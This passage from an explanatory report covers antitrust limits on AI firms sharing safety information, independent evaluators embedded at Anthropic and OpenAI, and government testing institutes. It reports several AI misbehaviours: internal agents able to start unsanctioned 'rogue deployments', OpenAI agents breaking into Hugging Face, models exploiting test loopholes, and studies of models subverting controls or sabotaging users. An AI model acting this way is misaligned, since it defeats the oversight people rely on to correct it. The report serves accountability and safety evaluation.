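| Prices, discounts or costs | High | Rivals can match prices instead of undercutting them |
| Chip orders or planned computing capacity | High | Rivals learn how much it will be able to sell |
| Launch dates of unreleased models | High | Rivals can delay their own launches without fear of losing customers |
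| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Medium | The warning also reveals what it is about to sell |
| A jailbreak and a way to block it | Low | Rivals learn how to protect users, and little about its plans |
| Signs of an attack or of distillation | Low | Each company can still decide how to respond |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, therefore needs the most care. A warning such as "Our next model can break into corporate networks, and we launch it in March" is useful but also contains commercial information. A member could leave out the launch date and any exact test scores, describe only the danger and how to defend against it, and send the warning to safety staff who have no say in product decisions.

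### When the hub carries the collusion

Competitors can collude without talking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, several competitors (the spokes) deal with the same outside party (the hub), which passes information or recommendations between them. Separate contracts with one hub are not illegal in themselves. A conspiracy also requires some understanding among the competitors, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

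Recent American cases concern software that recommends prices. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave the software current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations. In August 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Mayer Brown concludes that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information.

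An evaluator or industry body could become a hub in the same way. Suppose an evaluator is testing unreleased models from companies A and B. If it tells A that B won't launch before March, A can take its time. If it then tells B that A is willing to wait, the two companies have coordinated their launches without communicating directly, and the evaluator may even think this has made the world safer.

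Averages can still reveal individual companies' figures. If two developers each report their planned spending on compute and the hub publishes the average, each can double the average and subtract its own figure to find the other's. With six developers, each learns only the total for the other five, but that may still reveal a lot if most of them have published their plans. In 2023, US agencies withdrew health-care guidance that other industries had also relied on. It had generally accepted surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than 25% of the total. The Forum has enough members to meet the five-company minimum, but a single very large spender could exceed the 25% limit.

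The Forum's members also have financial ties to each other. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. An investor already has some reason to compete less aggressively with a company it partly owns, so a regulator might examine more closely the information the two companies share through a hub.

### US guidance after the 2024 withdrawal

US companies have less official guidance on working with competitors than they did in 2024. That December, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew guidelines from 2000 that had set out "safety zones", within which the Department of Justice and the FTC would not normally challenge a collaboration. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, reports that the agencies took public comments on a replacement from February to May but had not issued one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) also described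 the revision as unfinished in July.

In September, the Justice Department was considering guidance specific to AI safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Developers can also request a business review letter, in which the department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed to know what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

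Such guidance covers only what the agencies will do, so customers and state governments can still sue. Courts may find the agencies' view persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. Among other things, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and development limits, for instance on training compute or on the use of AI to improve AI. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers could begin without waiting for an exemption. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with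 Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs object to a collective decision but not to each company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Much of their case rests on public replies from the other companies' leaders, who approved of the essay the day it was published. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to act, not only that their leaders agreed with the essay.

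The risk is still large enough to deter a cautious lawyer, because successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million.

Congress could remove much of this risk. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, including distillation by foreign adversaries, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. Assistance includes hardware, software, data and staff, so the exemption could plausibly cover a developer that lent a rival compute or model access for a safety test.

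The second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need the department's approval. The notice would stay confidential.

Both exemptions would apply only if the companies' purpose was, except for an insubstantial part, exclusively to reduce the risk. Companies would have to prove this and their good faith in court. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the overall risk. The bill excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts from the first exemption but lists no such exclusions for the second, so courts would have to use the purpose test to catch abuses there.

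The purpose test might be hard to pass. If Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training for three months, they would save a great deal of money and neither would fall behind the other. A plaintiff would argue that they paused partly for these benefits. The companies would need records from the time showing why they paused, and ideally evidence that the pause hurt them.

According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the exemptions would cover agreements made through the Forum, and Google supports the bill. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had included it in an annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's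 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Several antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption seemed to be "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that the law already allows legitimate work on safety and security. Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

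The sceptics are probably right about the Forum's current work, since jailbreaks and attack warnings resemble the cyber information that the agencies approved sharing in 2014. Their case is weaker for an agreement on pace. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law permits restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. A court might accept these arguments, but developers would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. Voluntary promises wouldn't protect them either. *AI #188* interprets the White House accord that six technology companies signed that September as permission to meet and agree on safety standards, but only Congress can change the Sherman Act.

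Congress could instead impose the limits. Developers would then not need to make an agreement with each other, and companies that would have refused to join one would have to comply too. Ferguson's worry about regulation would still apply, because a rule that OpenAI can easily afford to follow might ruin a smaller company.

### A body that its members pay for

Critics suspect that industry bodies protect the companies that fund them. The Forum's members choose what to share and whom to admit. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business associations, which exist to promote their members' common interests. Smaller developers also complain that if members fix a jailbreak months before outsiders hear of it, the outsiders' products will look less safe. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said of the proposed waiver that AI's rules "cannot be written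 by a small group of commercially aligned companies" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

The Forum replies that it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures and wanted to inform the debate. He described the Forum's purpose as advancing safety and security, and said it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. The Forum's plan to share information with other frontier developers also partly answers the complaint about outsiders.

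The policy prevents one kind of abuse, but members can still lobby for their own interests, as Google did when it endorsed a bill that would benefit the Forum. Meserole also urged Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones, which may be good advice but favours the organisation he runs.

The no-lobbying policy also doesn't show what the Forum would do if the public needed to know something that embarrassed a member. The Forum is most credible when its members' interests match the public's. Every member benefits if a rival blocks a jailbreak, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. A member gains much less by reporting that its own unreleased model is dangerous, and the agreement lets the member decide whether to report it.

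### Trust questions for peer coordination

The answers depend on whether members only exchange warnings, agree on test methods or hand the tests to a third party.

| | The Forum's agreement | Common test methods | Third-party testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the model? | Only its developer | Only its developer, before release | The third party sees its outputs |
| Who can see the test? | Members see the jailbreaks and test data that others contribute | Everyone, if the test is public | The third party, and the tested developer if it records the questions |
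| Who can falsify the result? | A member can withhold or misdescribe a finding | Each developer, because it runs its own tests | The developer can submit a different model; the third party can misreport a score |
| Who can cut off access? | Any member can stop sharing | Any developer can stop using the method | The developer can close the account; funders can withdraw their money |
| Who decides what is published? | The Forum and its members | The developers that sign the joint report | The third party, if its contract guarantees publication |

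## Independent evaluators that work for several competing developers

METR is the closest thing the AI industry has to a shared evaluator. It lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them. METR wrote the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' help.

A shared evaluator can give every developer the same test. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for each model, and it retested models when it enlarged the set of tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this as a good way to compare systems. Rivals that test each other find such comparisons harder. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, for example, they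 had trouble with software built for Claude. But a shared evaluator also learns unannounced facts about several competitors, and each of them has to trust it to keep those facts confidential.

### How METR keeps rivals' secrets apart

METR published an outline of its confidentiality rules in February 2026. The rules sort information into six levels, from public to siloed, and METR labels chat channels and documents with their level so that staff don't have to remember it. The most restricted level covers unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and which developer made them.

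Suppose a developer gives METR early access to a model:

1. METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name, and they refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab".
2. Only the researchers on that project can send prompts to the model or read its answers.
3. They work in a secret copy of METR's code, because colleagues, and in some cases the public, can read the original.
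4. Software stops anyone from sharing the project's documents outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked them for sharing.

Assigning a separate team to each model reduces the number of people who could leak a given secret. If 20 researchers can all see four unreleased models, 20 people could leak the secrets of any one model. With a separate team of five for each model, only five could, and an attacker who takes over one researcher's account reaches one model instead of four.

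Many of the rules are meant to prevent accidental disclosures. For example, a calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. A denial can also reveal information. If a journalist knows that METR is testing a model from one of four developers, and staff deny working with three of them, the journalist can infer that it is the fourth. The policy also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets, where a confident bet could reveal inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

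METR's staff log in with phishing-resistant security keys, mostly from approved devices, and an internal gateway checks permission for every request to a model. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its security controls at a given date. A Type II report would test whether those controls worked over several months. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, though METR believes neither exposed sensitive information.

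Researchers who visit several developers will remember what each one does, and no rule can prevent that. METR's policy also limits what its staff tell the public. For example, outside official publications, they should avoid saying that a developer "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability". Such a remark would be useful to competitors, but avoiding it may also keep useful information from legislators.

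### One report on four developers

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It wanted to know whether the AI agents they used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March.
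2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
4. METR combined this material with its own tests and public sources in a single report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the text.

Anthropic also let a METR employee spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in how it monitored its internal agents. An Anthropic staff member had started this project separately, and METR included some of the findings in the report.

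METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR's website now lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

Combining the findings made it easier for rivals to take part, since METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. But it also weakened the pressure on each company to improve, because customers and regulators could not easily tell whose monitoring was worst. Anonymity was also limited with only four participants, because a company that recognised none of its own practices in an anonymous example would know that the example described one of its three competitors.

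The companies could redact or anonymise any of their unpublished information. METR noted such changes in the report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the disclosure of their information. METR acknowledges that this arrangement was not designed to provide robust accountability.

If developers can withdraw from an evaluation without readers knowing, the published results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and half of those 20 withdraw before publication. Readers would then find a problem at 11% of the remaining 90 companies instead of 20% of the original 100. METR could reduce this bias by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

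METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might drop such claims anyway, but METR also needed these companies' cooperation for its next report.

### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

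Both companies signed agreements with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's.

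SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and METR is in the third. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. In the tables below, a dash marks a term that the sources cited in this section don't give.

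| Anthropic's agreements | METR | SecureBio | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Limited, for a narrow review | More limited than METR's |
| Staff | Six, with office space and company hardware | — | — |
| Duration | — | One review, after which Anthropic may extend its rights | Five-year investment plan |
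| Topic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Model tests, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Anthropic must approve the report | — |
| Right to publish | Yes, and METR can publicly question redactions | Only with approval | More limited than METR's |
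| Funding | METR takes no payment | — | Anthropic pays |

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to CNA, they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

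On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two organisations. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Another of the four, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four projects.

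| OpenAI's agreements | METR and Redwood (pilot) | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, training data and staff | Selected checkpoints and records from one training run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
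| Staff | One researcher from each, with an escort | Six | — | OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Topic | Monitoring of internal agents | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring training and correcting unwanted behaviour |
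| Redaction right | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information | — |
| Right to publish | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61 pages | Two reports | — | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Yes, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | — | METR takes no payment | No payment; OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace | — |

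Apollo's project is the most ambitious of the four. Its team will examine four claims by OpenAI: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests don't bring out this behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover the other three.

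METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope as of November.

Transluce can request more access as it works, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader study of about eight weeks that would also look at how test results affect decisions to release a model. For now, it cannot publish results on internal-only models, so if it finds that such a model deceives people more than the released ones do, the public won't learn this from its report. Transluce will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's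 board, which can also hear disputes about access.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. This help may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to rely on Goodfire's judgement of OpenAI.

### When a developer redacts the evidence

A redaction does less damage if the evaluator can tell readers how it affected the conclusions. The 2026 agreements differ widely in whether they allow this. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the monitoring pilot that summer, METR and Redwood wrote their own summary but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions limit their conclusions. At Anthropic, METR can go further and publicly dispute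 a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

These rights depend on the particular deal, even when the parties are the same, and have not improved steadily. No company could veto the Frontier Risk Report. Later the same year, Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

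Suppose Apollo concludes that training encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, and OpenAI redacts the transcripts that support this. Apollo can still publish the conclusion and say that important evidence is missing. If OpenAI then disputes the conclusion, readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the transcripts. The redaction makes OpenAI somewhat less credible, but it also makes Apollo's criticism harder to prove.

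Another solution is to let an evaluator judge the redactions themselves. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed four things:

- What kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
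- Whether its stated reasons were sound
- Whether the redactions balanced commercial interests against the public's interest in transparency
- Whether the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Only two of the redacted items mattered to its assessment: estimates of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public statement that it had shared this information with METR. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement, but they had more information than the redactions alone would have given them.

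### Fear of leaks to rivals

Those compute estimates also show why redaction causes arguments. An evaluator needs to know how much Anthropic scaled up its training to judge whether a new model might be much more capable than the last, but a competitor would like to know that figure too. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, but gives no example of an evaluator doing so.

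Evaluators are only a small part of the risk that a developer's secrets will reach a competitor, though the fear is reasonable. Thousands of employees know their company's secrets, and California law lets most of them leave for a competitor. An evaluation team of six adds few people to that number. Evaluators are unusual because they can legitimately work with several developers in the same year. METR, for example, had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026.

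As safeguards, the companies have discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods.

Both safeguards have drawbacks. An observer from the company may discourage employees from speaking freely, and separate teams need more specialists. An evaluator that wanted six people at each of four developers would need 24, and it could not simply move its best researcher to the company with the most worrying model. Large firms such as Accenture could staff separate teams more easily than small non-profits.

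A shared evaluator has a strong incentive to keep developers' information confidential, because if it leaked one developer's plans, the others would probably stop working with it too. Medieval traders had the same incentive to be honest when judges kept records of cheats. The risk of losing business deters an organisation more than it deters an individual researcher who is about to take a job elsewhere.

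### Whom evaluators can question

Employees can explain what a company left out of its documents. Apollo's researchers can speak only to people OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

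A short list can leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if the company chooses it honestly. Suppose ten of 500 employees know about a fault in the monitoring system, and OpenAI authorises 20 people at random. The chance that the list includes at least one of the ten is about 34%. If employees could approach evaluators freely, and each of the ten had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the evaluators would have a 65% chance of hearing about the fault. A company that wanted to hide the fault could also leave all ten off the list.

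Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer says that a monitor failed for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It is fair to protect OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but the rule works well only if Apollo can get the records it needs to check those remarks itself.

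Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access would let them see what staff discuss and perhaps which problems staff thought worth raising, but it would also expose a great deal of personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. A compromise might be to let evaluators search the channels of agreed teams.

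Even an evaluator with full access may not have time to read everything a developer hands over. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

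### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

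OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedded evaluators.

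Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, their open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He may still have broken a rule that OpenAI was entitled to enforce. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expects the dismissals to make people at OpenAI speak less freely. This could harm outside evaluations even if OpenAI was right, because employees who don't know exactly what the rules allow have good reason to tell METR or Apollo less than they are permitted to.

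All three researchers criticised the November agreements. Balesni said that before he left, he had seen outside evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access that it had already promised publicly. He and his former colleagues argue that the resulting terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They know the company well but have a personal dispute with it. The published restrictions on staff and redactions independently support their argument.

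### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators can also be too lenient because they depend on developers for money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one later.

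In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter on the independence of embedded teams. It says that an evaluator should not:

- belong to a frontier AI company or answer to one
- have other significant business with one
- accept any payment that depends on its findings

More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the letter on 18 September, and the number later passed 200. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day. The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025, which seems to conflict with the letter's rule on other business. Accenture has many clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic. But if Faculty criticised Claude harshly, Accenture might find it harder to sell services built on Claude.

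The letter allows developers to pay a fixed fee. The evaluator then earns nothing extra for a favourable report, but may still hope for another contract. If a client leaves, an evaluator with four clients that pay equally loses a quarter of its income, while one with a single client loses all of it. Serving several rivals therefore makes an evaluator more independent, unless the other clients also leave because they fear the same criticism.

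METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their executives for its work. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR does accept free model access and computing from developers, which it uses partly for its own research. Outside funding cannot buy access that a developer refuses to sell, so METR still depends on developers' cooperation.

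The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to thezvi, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is still an awkward choice to audit OpenAI when it is worth that much to OpenAI as a supplier or acquisition.

Anthropic says funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system of independent safety inspectors. A similar fund for AI would weaken the link between a developer's payment and its own evaluator, but developers would still need to give up control over who gets the money.

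### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his 12 September essay that embedded evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly committed to "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

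The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less demanding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page document is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep this promise by hiring one firm for a narrow review and publishing nothing.

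Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to Amodei's pledge. METR has broad access but may not see model architecture, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio's agreement doesn't meet the pledge because SecureBio needs approval to publish. Anthropic defends this as a way to start working with evaluators it doesn't yet know well.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's words. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Short pilots are a sensible start, but OpenAI would need to make later ones much broader to keep its promise.

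ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman had set 17 days earlier. OpenAI had also published its own principles for outside assessments on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can keep attackers from using an unfixed weakness, but an open-ended one would give the developer another way to suppress a finding.

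### Trust questions for shared evaluators

1. Who can see the model? The evaluator's project team sees its answers, usually its reasoning and sometimes its checkpoints. A rival sees nothing unless someone leaks, although a public report may still tell it how capable the model is.
2. Who can see the test? The developer can, and embedding makes this easier. METR uses company hardware at Anthropic, and Transluce will use OpenAI's devices. An evaluator that runs a private test set on such machines can no longer assume that the questions are secret, which matters if it plans to use them at another developer.
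3. Who can falsify the result? A developer can withhold records or supply a model that differs from the one it uses. The evaluator's choices also matter. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited loopholes. Two honest evaluators could therefore publish very different figures.
4. Who can cut off access? The developer can refuse requests or decline to renew the contract. In the Frontier Risk Report, it could also withdraw without telling the public.
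5. Who decides what is published? METR has the final say at Anthropic, subject to redactions it can dispute. Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions but not all of the supporting evidence, and SecureBio needs permission to publish anything.

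## Government institutes as testers

A government can pay for its own evaluators, so they don't need donations or fees from developers. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a small centre in the Commerce Department, which the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

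### What a state adds to a test

Governments know things about attackers that private evaluators don't. A private evaluator testing whether a model would help someone break into a power grid has to guess which steps attackers find difficult, while an intelligence agency may have observed real attempts. CAISI can draw on experts from across the government, and its agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency.

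These links also create a risk, because a security agency that learns how a model breaks into computers could use the technique instead of helping to block it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a developer with customers abroad has to consider how those customers would view the risk.

A state tester has no AI model to sell, so it has less use for a developer's secrets than a rival does. It may still want its own country's companies to succeed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI's instructions include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European customer might therefore hesitate to trust CAISI's praise of an American model or its criticism of a Chinese one.

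### From the 2024 agreements to the joint test of o1

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its UK counterpart on feedback to the companies.

The two institutes already had a memorandum of understanding to develop a common approach to testing. Under it, AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. A developer that gave one institute access to a model therefore had to expect that institute to share its findings with the other.

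That autumn, the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They ran separate tests and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives these results:

| Institute and subject | Tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, hacking | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK, hacking | "Apprentice" level tasks from a set of 47, of which 32 were private | 36% | 46% |
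| US, improving AI models | Public challenges | 48% | 49% |
| UK, software engineering | Private tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK, general reasoning | Private tasks | 57% | 58% |

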